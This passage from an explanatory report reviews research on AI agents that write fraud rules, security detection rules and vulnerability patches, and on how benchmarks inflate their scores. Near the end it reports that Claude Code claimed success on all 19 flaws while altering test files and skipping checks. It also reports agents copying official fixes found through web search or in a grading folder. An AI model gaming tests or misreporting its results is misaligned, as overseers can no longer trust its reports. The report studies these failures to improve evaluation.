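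The advantage over a conventional model is much less certain. SR-Fraud blocked 6.08% of payments, and a system that blocks more will usually catch more fraud. When CatBoost could block the same number of payments, 982, none of the differences was statistically significant. A company that already retrains its model every month therefore can't conclude from this experiment that SR-Fraud would catch more fraud for the same number of blocked payments. Tan and colleagues ran the full replay only once, so the intervals don't include variation in the language model's answers between runs.

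The coordinated attack in week 8, a burst of 206 low-value frauds, tested how the system handles something new. SR-Fraud's recall on the burst was 41.7 points higher than that of a CatBoost model trained only once, while monthly retraining raised CatBoost's recall by only 9.2 points. But the scoring model without learned rules was already 38.4 points ahead, because it detected the burst from recent transactions. The labels for week 8 would have arrived after the replay ended, so the rule-writing agent could not have learned from the attack, however quickly rules were drafted or approved.

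The rules mattered more for a separate group of 55 high-value frauds. The scoring model's recall on this group was 16.4 points lower than that of the CatBoost model trained once. Adding the learned rules raised it to 10.9 points above the CatBoost model's, which means about 15 more frauds were caught.

### Lessons without a test

Tan and colleagues also adapted a method called Reflexion so that a language model wrote notes about its errors each week and read them when scoring the next week's payments. The notes drew on the same evidence as SR-Fraud's rules, but no program tested the lessons in them.

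This version blocked 14.8%, 32.2% or 41.4% of payments, depending on the language model. It caught more fraud than SR-Fraud did, but it also blocked many legitimate payments. At the 41.4% rate, it blocked nearly 6,700 payments in a sample with 813 frauds, so at least 88% of the blocked payments were legitimate.

The comparison puts written notes at a slight disadvantage because the researchers deliberately used a prompt with no instructions to be cautious. Blocking only payments at risk level 5 lowered one model's block rate to 4.3% and made it more precise than the CatBoost model trained once, but another model still blocked 12.1%. Written notes can help, but a company would not know in advance how many customers the notes would lead it to turn away.

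### The agent's share of the gain

SR-Fraud began the nine weeks with rules it had built from the preceding four months of data. When Tan and colleagues kept those rules but switched off the weekly updates, recall fell by only 0.5 points and the share of fraudulent money caught fell by 4.3 points. Most of the gain therefore came from the initial rules, which a person would have had plenty of time to review. Weekly updates mattered more with two other language models, raising the share of fraudulent money caught by 11.2 and 5.9 points.

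The researchers also replaced the agent with three conventional rule miners and kept the same admission test. The best miner raised recall by 11.4 points and precision by 0.8 over the CatBoost model trained once, while the agent raised them by 12.3 and 4.5. The miners came this close only when they searched the fields the agent had selected. When they searched all the raw fields, every miner caught less of the fraudulent money.

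The agent's shortlist had 37 possible conditions, compared with 527 in the raw data, which cut the number of three-part combinations from about 24 million to 8,473. Much of the agent's value seems to come from narrowing the search, which Coinbase's signal-search tool already does for human analysts. Tan and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these comparisons, so the agent's lead over the best miner could be partly luck.

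Another test shows that the scoring model depends heavily on correct data. The researchers gave it the right payment but a different customer's history. Among customers with at least three earlier transactions, the block rate rose from 4.5% to 60.6%. A faulty database join could cause the same mix-up, and testing the rules themselves would not prevent it.

### The same rule at a lower fraud rate

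About 5.04% of the payments in the SR-Fraud sample were fraudulent, far more than in most payment systems, because Tan and colleagues kept every confirmed fraud but only an undisclosed share of the legitimate payments. This sampling makes the experiment manageable but inflates precision.

A fraud rule's precision depends on how common fraud is. A rule might catch 60% of fraud and wrongly flag 1% of legitimate payments. Among 100,000 payments with a fraud rate of 5.04%, it catches 3,024 frauds and flags about 950 legitimate payments, for a precision of about 76%. If the fraud rate is 0.1%, the same rule catches 60 frauds and flags 999 legitimate payments, for a precision of under 6%.

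At the 0.6% fraud rate that Tan and colleagues mention for their training data, the rule's precision would be about 27%. To know how many customers a rule will turn away, a company has to measure the rule at the company's own fraud rate.

Recall doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the frauds. If the researchers dropped legitimate payments at random, the system that was more precise in the sample would also be more precise on full traffic, but the gap between the two systems could be very different.

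### Rules for a model's blind spots

The other test on recent payment data comes from eBay. Companies are often reluctant to change a fraud model that many other decisions depend on. In *Patching the Blind Spots*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) left such a model unchanged and added rules on top. Language models were given a summary of how the fraud model makes decisions, including which fields it gives little weight, and proposed rules based on those fields. A matching rule raises or lowers a payment's risk score instead of deciding the case. Switching the rules off restores the original scores exactly.

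eBay approves a small group of payments regardless of their risk score, and Qu and colleagues tested the rules on this group. They could therefore see the outcomes of payments that the company would normally have blocked, which the SR-Fraud sample does not contain. With precision held equal, the rules raised recall by 2.26 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.84 to 2.90. Continuing to train the fraud model on newer data made it worse, by 7.69 points even with careful tuning, because the training data contained only payments that earlier filters had approved.

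The gain depended heavily on which language model wrote the rules. When each model was used alone, recall changed by −0.28, +2.27 and +3.88 points. On a public set of bank-account applications, the model that did best at eBay was among the worst. Qu and colleagues averaged the results of all three, which reduced the risk of harm but lost some of the best model's gain. On the public data, the averaged rules made almost no difference.

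When Tan and colleagues tried newer versions of their three scoring models, all three caught less fraud than the older ones. A company that switches language models would therefore have to repeat its tests, even if it keeps the same instructions.

Qu and colleagues also tested the rules on seven months of past payments against an older fraud model that eBay had used in production. They set the rules using data from February 2026 and did not adjust them afterward. At equal recall, the rules raised precision by an average of 5.64 points from March to September, which suggests that agent-written rules can remain useful for more than a few weeks. eBay has not used the rules on live payments, and the researchers did not compare them with mined rules.

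### A fraud pipeline designed to run without people

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, go furthest in removing people from the work. A user supplies a table of past cases and says which column marks fraud. One agent describes the data, another chooses a type of model and writes the code to train it, and a third revises the code for up to 20 rounds. The result is a trained fraud model rather than a set of written rules, so a reviewer can't read each condition, as they can with SR-Fraud.

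Chen and colleagues tested SAGE on five datasets with fraud rates from 0.13% to 9.76%. SAGE beat five alternatives in 24 of 25 comparisons. One of the alternatives was the average result of three human data scientists, and SAGE's overall lead over them was not statistically significant. On a large set of online purchases, SAGE's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.782, compared with 0.777 for the data scientists. Its largest lead over them, 0.997 to 0.877, was on simulated mobile payments, which may contain patterns that real fraud lacks.

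The researchers split each dataset into training and test data at random instead of by date. A model could therefore learn from payments made after the ones it had to judge, which is impossible in live use. Fraud that changes over time would look easier to catch than it is. SAGE's scores show that agents can do the routine work of a data scientist, but they are little evidence of how the resulting model would perform on future payments.

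SAGE also makes a decision that the business would normally make. A language model reads the description of the data and sets the minimum share of fraud that the finished model should catch. It chose 75% for the online purchases. In one run, SAGE rejected a version with a better F1 score because it caught only 71.8% of the fraud. Whether a few more points of recall justify wrongly blocking more customers depends on what each kind of mistake costs the company, and the table of past cases doesn't include those costs.

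### Agent-written rules against cyberattacks

Security teams use written rules to flag malicious emails, suspicious log entries and hostile network traffic. These rules are easier to test than fraud rules because experts can label an email within minutes, and researchers who simulate an attack already know which activity is malicious. The results show the kinds of mistakes agents make when labels are not delayed.

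The email security company Sublime compared its agent with its experts. In *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025) removed one human-written rule at a time from the agent's reference material. They gave the agent a single malicious email that the missing rule would have caught and asked it to write a rule. They then ran the agent's rule and the human-written one on about 45,000 emails. The paper lists 18 held-out rules and gives results for 11.

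In 10 of the 11 cases, the agent's rule produced no false alarms. But most of the agent's rules were much narrower than the human ones, and together they made 740 correct matches, compared with 3,345 for the human rules. The human rule for fake voicemail notices caught 304 malicious emails with 40 false alarms, and the agent's caught six with none. The only agent rule that raised false alarms was for emails impersonating Coinbase. It caught 116 malicious emails with 16 false alarms, while the human rule caught 33 with two.

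Bertiger and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, because the human experts had seen many examples of each attack and the agent had seen one. Their scoring method also favours narrow rules. It averages a rule's precision with the share of its matches that are malicious and that no other rule catches, without counting the attacks the rule misses. As a result, the agent's voicemail rule scored 0.92 and the human one 0.83. A team that judged its agent by this score alone could end up with many precise rules that are rarely useful. At Sublime, a reviewer approves the agent's rules, and a match normally leads to further investigation instead of an automatic block.

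In *RulePilot*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that turns a written description of an attack into a search rule for Splunk, a system that companies use to monitor their logs. The agent plans the rule in a simplified form, translates it into Splunk's language, runs it and revises it. They tested it on 229,968 log entries from 61 simulated attacks. For eight of the 13 types of attacker behaviour, every alert was correct, but the share of malicious entries the rules caught varied widely. For theft of passwords and other credentials, one of those eight, the rules missed 55% of the malicious entries. For attempts to gain higher access rights, they missed 79%, often because the description left out the telltale behaviour. Wang and colleagues conclude that people must check the final rules because language models have trouble matching conditions to the right log fields.

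Their *user study*, on the project's website, shows how such a check can fail. Computer science students and cybersecurity interns had to write a rule that detects people who add themselves to a user group, a common way to gain extra access. Without RulePilot, the students took 23 minutes and the interns 15. With it, both groups took three minutes, including the time to make a small correction to a field name. The study covers a single task and does not give the number of participants.

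An expert and a language model assessed whether the finished rules matched the description, and the study rates both RulePilot rules as correct. Neither rule works as printed. Each marks events in which the person making the change is also the person affected, then builds a summary table that omits the mark. The students' rule then searches for the missing mark, so it can never raise an alert. The interns' rule doesn't search for it and raises an alert whenever someone's changes to a group involve exactly one user, which is routine for an administrator. Both rules ran in Splunk without errors, but testing them on two made-up log entries, one of a person adding themselves to a group and one of an administrator adding a colleague, would have exposed both mistakes.

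Li, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *GRIDAI*, built this kind of test into the agents' work. Their agents write rules for Suricata, a program that scans network traffic for attacks. When a new attack arrives, the agents decide whether to write a new rule or extend an old one, and they run every draft in Suricata. To guard against changes that break a working rule, the system stores an example attack for each rule and requires an extended rule to catch both that attack and the new one.

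On traffic from a cyber defence exercise, the rules caught 206 of 216 attacks and raised no alarms on more than 18,000 harmless samples. Without the test runs in Suricata, detection fell from 95.4% to 72.2%, and 14% of the rules were invalid. Without the stored examples, detection fell to 86.6%, and 0.9% of harmless samples set off alarms. When the agents could not extend old rules, they produced 73 rules instead of 27 and caught no more attacks.

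These results probably overstate the agents' performance. Li and colleagues selected the attacks with an existing set of human-written rules, so the test included only attacks that people already knew how to catch. Finding no false alarms in 18,000 harmless samples is also consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about one in 6,000, which would mean many false alarms a day on a busy network.

Fraud teams can copy part of this approach by keeping the confirmed frauds that led to each rule and testing the rule on them again whenever an agent edits it. They can't check for false alarms as quickly because of the label delay.

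### What a replay leaves out

A replay doesn't change past records, so a payment that SR-Fraud would have blocked still appears in the customer's history when the model scores the next one. Tan and colleagues expect this to matter little after a confirmed fraud, since Coinbase usually bars the customer. It could matter more before confirmation, or when the system wrongly blocks an honest customer. That customer might try again, contact support or leave for a competitor, but the data don't include these reactions.

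Most importantly, fraudsters respond to new rules in real life, and a replay of past data cannot show this. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces a sequence of payment attempts after repeated rejections, with rapid retries using several cards at one fixed amount and then more retries at a lower amount. A rule based on this pattern matched 3.95% of the payment histories that led to fraud and 0.25% of the legitimate ones, so the behaviour is not unique to one attacker.

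This is a particular concern for SR-Fraud because all its blocking rules include a condition on the amount. Suppose a rule blocks certain payments above $200, and the past data contain 50 matching frauds of $250 each. In the replay, the rule appears to save $12,500. If 30 of the fraudsters would have tried again at $190 and succeeded, the true saving is $6,800. The replay can also underestimate the saving, since an attacker who fails at the first attempt may give up and never make the later payments that the replay still counts as losses.

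The seven-month replay at eBay also can't show how fraudsters would adapt to the rules under test, because fraudsters in those months were adapting to the system eBay was actually running. Shadow mode can't show this either, because rules in shadow mode take no action that fraudsters could react to.

None of these experiments included a live trial, which would show how fraudsters react. If a company tested a rule on half of its customers, though, fraudsters might move to the other half. Fraud would then fall in one group and rise in the other, making the rule look more effective than it is. The company would also have to check whether total fraud had fallen.

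## How patching agents work and how they score on known vulnerabilities

Researchers can test patching agents quickly because they don't have to wait for labels, and they have done so on hundreds of known vulnerabilities. Several teams have also had experts read the patches, and each time the experts found some that were wrong despite passing the automatic checks.

### One bug through the pipeline

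libsndfile is an open-source library that reads audio files. One of the compressed formats it supports stores sound in blocks. Each block begins with 4 bytes of setup data per channel, and the decoder unpacks the rest in groups of 4 bytes per channel. The file states its own block size, and libsndfile didn't check that this size left room for a whole number of groups. A stereo file with 20-byte blocks, for example, has 12 bytes left after the setup data, or one and a half groups. The decoder unpacks two groups anyway and writes the extra samples past the end of the memory reserved for them.

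In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) tested their patching agent, Kumushi, on this bug and 177 others. The first step is to reproduce the crash by running the program on the malformed audio file with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it touches memory it shouldn't. The crash shows that the flaw is real, and the tool's report lists the functions that were active when the program crashed.

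The agent next has to locate the cause, which may be far from the crash. libsndfile crashed in the decoder, but the mistake was in the function that opens the file and accepts its block size. Wang and colleagues studied 24 bugs that an older agent, PatchAgent, had failed to fix in ten attempts. It never looked at the right place in nine cases, and in another nine it looked there, read more code and then edited something else.

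Kumushi therefore collects more evidence before it writes anything. It spends up to 12 hours altering the crashing file to get other files that also crash, and records which functions run each time. It adds functions that handle related data, then ranks all of them. Related clues form a group, each group gets a score between 0 and 1, and the scores combine as

s = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

In one example, a function scores 0.85 because it was active at the crash and 0.95 because it helped allocate and free the memory involved. Its combined score is 1 − 0.15 × 0.05, or 0.9925. Each group of clues has a cap, so a function with only memory clues can't score above 0.95, however many it has. The language model receives the code of the 20 highest-ranked functions. For the libsndfile bug, the function that opens the file ranked first, ahead of the decoder.

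The agent then drafts a fix. An ordinary program rebuilds the software, reruns the proof of vulnerability and runs the project's own tests. If any step fails, the agent gets the error message and tries again, for up to 150 turns.

A patch that gets this far may still block only the file used to test it. A thorough pipeline therefore searches for variants by running a fuzzer on the patched program, starting from the original crashing file. Wang and colleagues did this for 12 hours per bug when they graded the patches. Finally, the agent should hand over the patch, the crash report, the proof of vulnerability and the test results so that a maintainer can repeat the checks.

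### Two patches for the same bug

Wang and colleagues gave the libsndfile bug to Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, as well as to Kumushi. Both ran on GPT-5.2, and both patches passed every automatic check, including the search for variants. In simplified form, the faulty decoder works like this:

```
while position < block_size:
    for each channel:
        repeat 8 times:
            samples[index] = next_sample()   # can write past the end
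```

Codex added a guard at the point where the program crashed:

```
            if index < total_samples:        # added
                samples[index] = next_sample()
```

Kumushi added a check to the function that opens the file:

```
if block_size < 4 * channels
   or (block_size - 4 * channels) mod (4 * channels) != 0:
    return "bad block size"                  # added
```

Codex's patch keeps the decoder from writing past the end, but the library still accepts an impossible block size and keeps decoding. Other code that relies on the block size may still go wrong. Kumushi's patch rejects the file before decoding starts. The expert raters called Codex's patch a symptom fix and Kumushi's a root-cause fix, so only Kumushi's is a correct patch. Codex had worked out the right condition, but after reading more of the surrounding code, it dropped most of it and kept only a minimum block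 size.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to test whether software could find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked unattended for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the flaws and patched 43, which is 68% of those planted and 80% of those found. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70, so some papers still cite a patch rate of 61%.

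In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) examined the code and results of all seven systems. Every system rebuilt the software and reran the proof of vulnerability before submitting a patch, and six also ran the project's tests. Only two used a fuzzer to search for variants. The scoring reflected how much of a developer's time each result would save. A patch earned up to six points and a proof of vulnerability up to two. A system could gain up to seven more points by correctly linking a patch to its proof and to related reports, or lose up to seven for a wrong link.

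The final ranking is a poor measure of patch quality, because reliability accounted for most of the difference in scores. Two strong systems stalled partway through, probably after one task filled their disks with about a terabyte of compiled files, while the winner, Team Atlanta, kept scoring throughout. Theori's system, one of the two that stalled, had a patch accuracy of only 32%, and another team's system had an accuracy of 23%, mainly because both submitted bursts of bad patches for one or two tasks.

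*PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes the part of Team Atlanta's system that wrote patches. That part submitted 42 patches, and the organisers accepted 31 (74%). Zhang and colleagues put the team's patch accuracy at 84%, so the two papers evidently count submissions differently.

A fuzzer can produce many crashes with a single cause, so PatchIsland had to filter out duplicates. In the final, 99 proofs of vulnerability traced back to 33 planted flaws. The system tested each new crash against the patches it had already written and dropped the crash if one of them stopped it. This saves maintainers from reading the same fix several times, but it depends on the earlier patch being correct. The number of flaws also depends partly on how they are defined. One patch corrected the length checks for the words `true`, `false` and `null` in a single function, which the organisers had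 counted as three flaws.

Kim and colleagues read the patches themselves and found that 27 of the 28 for planted flaws were correct, compared with only four of the 14 for flaws the organisers had not intended. They attribute the difference to the carefully designed functional tests that came with the planted flaws. The unintended flaws had no such tests, so a patch could pass by stopping the crash in almost any way. One wrong patch caught the error and returned an empty result, but left the faulty code that read the data unchanged. A newly discovered vulnerability in ordinary software is more like the unintended flaws, because nobody has yet written tests for it.

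### Patches that passed but were wrong

Zhang and colleagues also gave the 63 planted flaws, each with a working proof of vulnerability, to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and fixed 33 correctly. Another 20 of its patches passed the automatic checks, but experts found them wrong, so 38% of its passing patches were incorrect. A simple research agent did slightly worse, with 31 correct fixes and 46% of its passing patches wrong.

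Both agents and every system in the final failed to fix the same seven Java flaws. Four were endless loops, which give an agent little information because the program hangs instead of reporting where it failed. Agents often just added a fixed limit on the number of repetitions in such loops.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeats this test with newer models. The team made ten configurations by combining four coding tools with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 Codex, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro. Each configuration had up to three attempts at each of the 63 crashes and received the error output when an attempt failed. Team members then read all 630 patches and cross-checked 456 of them.

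The best configurations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities, or 71%, and the weakest fixed about 36. Across all ten configurations, 145 of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong, or roughly a quarter. That share was about 20% for the best configurations and 40% for the weakest. The wrong patches affected 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities, so a company couldn't avoid the problem by keeping a few difficult ones away from its agents.

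Team Atlanta sorted the errors by type, and some patches had more than one.

| What was wrong | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the program's normal behaviour | 55 | Added a needed check, but also an early exit that skips later work |
| Treated the symptom | 38 | Enlarged a buffer instead of correcting the size calculation |
| Added too weak a guard | 28 | Limited memory requests but still allowed huge ones |
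| Used the wrong function or type | 15 | Relied on a packet length that the attacker controls |
| Chose the wrong defence | 15 | Allowed certain protocols in a lookup feature that should have been disabled |
| Divided the reviewers | 4 | Made a reasonable but imperfect fix |

A patch with the most common error can fix the vulnerability and still break something else. A reviewer who checks only whether the vulnerability is gone could easily miss the error.

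The choice of model mattered more than the choice of tool. The clearest improvement came from replacing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6. GitHub's coding tool, Copilot, did better than Claude Code when both used Opus 4.6. But Team Atlanta ran each configuration only once, so gaps of a few patches could be luck. Models released since February 2026 may score higher.

### Combining and specialising agents

Generating several patches and choosing among them can give better results. Team Atlanta collected the passing patches from groups of three to ten configurations and asked another agent, Copilot with GPT-5.3 Codex, to pick the one most likely to be correct. On flaws where at least one passing patch was wrong, the chosen patches were correct more often than those of any single configuration for almost every group size. For the remaining sizes, they tied with the best configuration.

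Three candidate patches worked best on average. Adding more raised the cost proportionally and rarely helped. The team suggests that comparing candidates makes bad patches easier to spot, because a patch that fixes the cause often looks cleaner than one that adds many checks around the crash. Choosing among candidates still fails when all of them are wrong.

PatchIsland, by contrast, submits the first patch that passes. It starts with the agents most likely to be right, because some faster ones tended to write patches that delete a function or exit early, which can pass when tests are thin. Kim and colleagues tested it on 92 flaws from the Challenge, with models including GPT o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it produced plausible patches for 84. When each agent had five tries at each flaw, the two best agents each reached 84 on their own, and all five together reached 87.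 Combining agents added few plausible patches, but it kept the system running when one of them broke down.

Developers also have to decide how much of the procedure to set in advance. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs on 19 Java flaws from the Challenge. A fixed workflow takes every flaw through the same steps. A single agent chooses its own steps, using tools made for patching. In a multi-agent system, one agent looks for the cause and another writes the patch. The fourth design, Claude Code, is not specialised for security. The table shows how many of the 19 flaws each design patched.

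| Design | With GPT-5 | With Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 12 | 10 |
| Single agent | 12 | 13 |
| Multi-agent system | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Code | Not tested | 16 |

Claude Code's lead of three flaws could be luck, since the test was so small. Xu and colleagues graded the patches only with the proofs of vulnerability and functional tests. Dividing the work among agents did not consistently improve the results. On the harder flaws, the multi-agent system kept returning to earlier steps, which raised its cost.

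Claude Code reported success on all 19 flaws. When the researchers ran the full tests themselves, they found three cases in which the patched program failed or Claude Code had altered the test files. In one case, it changed a loop that a malformed address could cause to run forever, then stopped before trying every proof of vulnerability. A company should run the checks separately instead of relying on an agent's own report.

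The Kumushi experiment offers better evidence that specialised help can improve patches. Wang and colleagues compared Kumushi with Codex on 178 flaws in C and C++ programs, with both agents running on GPT-5.2. They first put the patches through automatic checks, including the 12-hour search for variants. Three raters with experience in security research then judged each patch that passed, without knowing which agent had written it.

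| Result, out of 178 flaws | Kumushi | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Patch stopped the known crash and passed the project's tests | 175 | 174 |
| Patch also survived the search for variants | 152 | 153 |
| Patch also removed the cause, according to the raters | 129 | 119 |

The automatic checks showed no clear difference between the two agents. The raters judged 85% of Kumushi's surviving patches and 78% of Codex's to be root-cause fixes, a gap that could be due to chance. Comparing patches for the same flaw gave a clearer result. Of the 144 flaws for which both agents had a surviving patch, the raters preferred Kumushi's patch for 68 and Codex's for 39, and had no preference for 37. If the agents were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

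Better fault location may not explain all of Kumushi's advantage, because its instructions also included guidelines for writing good fixes, which Codex did not receive. Kumushi cost an average of $4.02 per flaw, compared with $0.86 for Codex. Unrelated edits, which give a reviewer more to read, appeared in 28% of Kumushi's patches and 22% of Codex's.

Codex did better than Kumushi on a bug in the programming language mruby, where the mistake was in the compiler, far from the crash. Codex wrote a tool to decode the compiler's output and found the cause, while Kumushi only added a guard near the crash.

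### How weak tests inflate scores

Kumushi's success rate is 98%, 85% or 72%, depending on which row of the table counts as success. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (October 2026), Le, Shi and Xing set out to measure how much such choices matter, using 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects. For each bug, they hid from the agents the tests that the developers had added with their own fix.

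A bug in the programming language PHP shows what such tests add. The function `range()` produces a list of values, and the call `range(9.9, [])` made PHP crash. One possible patch stops the crash by raising an error when the inputs are of mixed types, but it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept by converting the text to a number. Both this patch and the developers' own fix pass PHP's older tests, but this patch fails the test that came with the developers' fix.

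Le and colleagues tested three Claude models with the same coding agent. The models received a description of each bug and instructions for building and testing the software, but no proof of vulnerability.

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7 scores 29.5 points higher when patches are judged by whether they stop the crash than when they are judged by whether they pass the developers' tests. About a third of its patches that stopped the crash failed those tests. The projects' older tests were little help in finding the bad patches, because at least 94% of each model's patches passed them.

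A developer's test may be too narrow and reject a reasonable alternative patch, so Le and colleagues treat the pass rate as a lower bound on quality.

*Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 Python vulnerabilities, included stronger checks from the start. Each vulnerability has an exploit test, which comes from the developers' fix and checks that the attack no longer works. The project's ordinary test suite serves as the functional test and checks that everything else still works.

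Across six approaches, 119 patches passed the exploit test and 104 passed both. Reviewers confirmed 98 as equivalent to the developers' fixes. Counting passes on the exploit test alone would have overstated the number of confirmed fixes by 21%.

Of the patches that passed both tests, 94% were correct, compared with 60% to 80% in Team Atlanta's experiment. The experiments differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that passing is much stronger evidence of a correct patch when the tests are good. But these exploit tests exist only because developers had already fixed the flaw. For a new vulnerability, someone first has to decide what the program should do and write a test for it.

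### How set-ups and leaked fixes change scores

The agents in Vul4Py ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The best of them, OpenHands, fixed 41 of the 100 flaws correctly, while the same model fixed only four when it had to write each patch in one attempt without running anything. These scores may overstate performance in live use, where the lines to change must first be found, because Bui and colleagues told every approach which files and lines the developers had changed.

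When Le and colleagues gave an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 instructions that explained how to build and test the software, the share of C and C++ crashes it stopped rose from 72% to 92%. The share of patches that passed the developers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%. These figures come from single runs on 25 bugs, so the 20-point rise amounts to five more crashes stopped.

Showing the agent the proof of vulnerability helped when the proof was readable. For bugs in Go code, where the proof was a short program, it raised the share of crashes stopped from 69% to 95% and the share of patches that passed the developers' tests from 42% to 48%. For C and C++ bugs, where the proof was usually an unreadable data file, it changed neither figure.

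This help is legitimate, and a maintainer would probably offer it too. But the same agent can score very differently on two benchmarks that provide different amounts of help.

Leaked fixes are a more serious problem, because an agent can score well by copying. Most benchmarks use past bugs whose fixes are public. Le and colleagues describe three leaks involving Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5:

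- With web search switched on, it downloaded the developers' fix within its first four actions after reading the bug description. It then cited the page in its report.
- With the project's full version history available, it found an earlier fix for a related bug and copied it almost line for line.
- With overly broad permissions, it opened a folder meant for the grading software, found the official patch and made identical edits.

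A sensible developer would also search the version history, so the fault lies with the benchmark. Le and colleagues found permission problems in about 5% of cases in a full run. If all of those problems turned failures into passes, they would raise a score by about five percentage points, enough to change the order of closely ranked systems. The study gives no comparable figure for web search or version history.

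Set-up errors can also lower scores. Agents often write their own tests, which can clash with the developers' tests when the grading software puts both in the same file. The software then marks a correct patch as a failure. These clashes could affect about 32% of cases in a run. In another set-up, Claude Code tried to consult a second model before each command, but the researchers' system had no connection to that model. This delayed every command by about two minutes, so an agent could run out of time on a large project.

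Le and colleagues surveyed 13 existing benchmarks and datasets, five of which researchers use with agents. None of the five addressed all nine problems the team looked for, and none blocked internet access at the network level.

Leaks are less of a concern for the tests based on the AI Cyber Challenge, because the organisers created most of the flaws themselves. Bui and colleagues cut off internet access and told agents not to use the version history. The Kumushi experiment used past bugs with public fixes, which GPT-5.2 may have seen in training. Such exposure could raise both agents' scores but is less likely to explain the difference between them.

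Buyers of patching tools face the same uncertainty when a seller quotes a success rate. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, suggests asking whether the score includes the maintainers' tests and whether the agent could access the internet or the project's history. Buyers should also ask what the agent's instructions included and how the seller counted timeouts and errors in the grading software.

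## The 1Password patching experiment and the dispute over it

In August 2026 the password-manager company 1Password published a much lower success rate for AI patching than the experiments above had found. Its research group, Off-by-1 Labs, asked two models to fix six serious vulnerabilities and judged only 26% of the patches to be complete fixes without unwanted side effects. A month later the security company Trail of Bits reanalysed the data and called the benchmark misleading. It reported that 86% of the patches it counted stopped the known attack, which is a different measure, so both figures can be right.

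### Six recent and difficult vulnerabilities

Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet chose severe, recent and hard-to-fix vulnerabilities for *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. The vulnerabilities are in the Linux kernel (a flaw nicknamed Copy Fail), Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging software Apache ActiveMQ, the Java toolkit Spring AI and Google's coding assistant Gemini CLI. Their average severity is 9.1 on the standard scale from 0 to 10. Each official fix changed several files, functions or code paths.

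All six vulnerabilities became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that the team wanted to avoid the inflated scores that older flaws can produce.

The team tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in three modes. In the first, the model wrote its patch in one attempt. In the second, it could revise the patch with feedback from a validator, and in the third, it explored the problem freely. For each vulnerability, the team used nine prompts that varied the tone, the instructions, and the accuracy and completeness of the information.

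Each model made 20 attempts with every combination of mode and prompt, or 540 attempts per vulnerability. Of the 6,480 total attempts, the researchers excluded 400 in which the model appeared to have looked for the official fix, which left 6,080. They had predicted that more than 30% of patches would fail or add a new vulnerability.

### Five outcomes

A patch counted as a success if it closed every known way to exploit the vulnerability and made no incorrect change to the software's behaviour. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), a revised summary of the study, sorts the patches into five groups.

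| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability without unwanted changes | 26.0% |
| Fixed it but wrongly changed the software's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left it open | About 49% |
| Fixed it but added a new vulnerability | About 2% |
| Left it open and added a new vulnerability | About 2% |

1Password combines the last three groups into a single figure of 53.9%. Their separate shares can be calculated from two totals in a Japanese summary by Yamashita (山下, 2026), *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」*, which reports that 51.5% of patches left the vulnerability open and 4.5% added a new one. These totals add up to more than 53.9% because the last group is counted in both.

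Some press reports made the result look better. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* gave a success rate of 47%, which is close to the combined share of the first two groups. But patches in the second group can do damage. Some rejected valid inputs along with malicious ones, and others subtly changed how the software read expressions.

More than a third of the patches in the first two groups were also fragile: they blocked access to the dangerous code without making that code safe. 1Password's *Closing the gap between assumption and reality* reports that 17% of all patches fixed the vulnerability robustly.

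### Good and bad guidance

1Password reports a success rate of just 31% even when the prompt contained only vetted, correct guidance, and 15% when the prompt was wrong about the cause or the direction of the fix. In a narrower comparison, Yamashita reports that 24.7% of patches succeeded with no suggested fix and 7.4% with a plausible but wrong one. In some of the cases with a wrong suggestion, the model followed the prompt even though its own tools had returned contradictory information.

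*Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a post by Davi Ottenheimer on his security blog flyingpenguin, cites the paper for a fall from 65.0% with correct guidance to 15.2% with wrong guidance. The 15.2% matches 1Password's number, but the 65.0% is more than twice 1Password's figure for correct guidance. The two sources may be counting different prompts or different kinds of fix. Wrong guidance clearly does harm, but the benefit of correct guidance remains uncertain.

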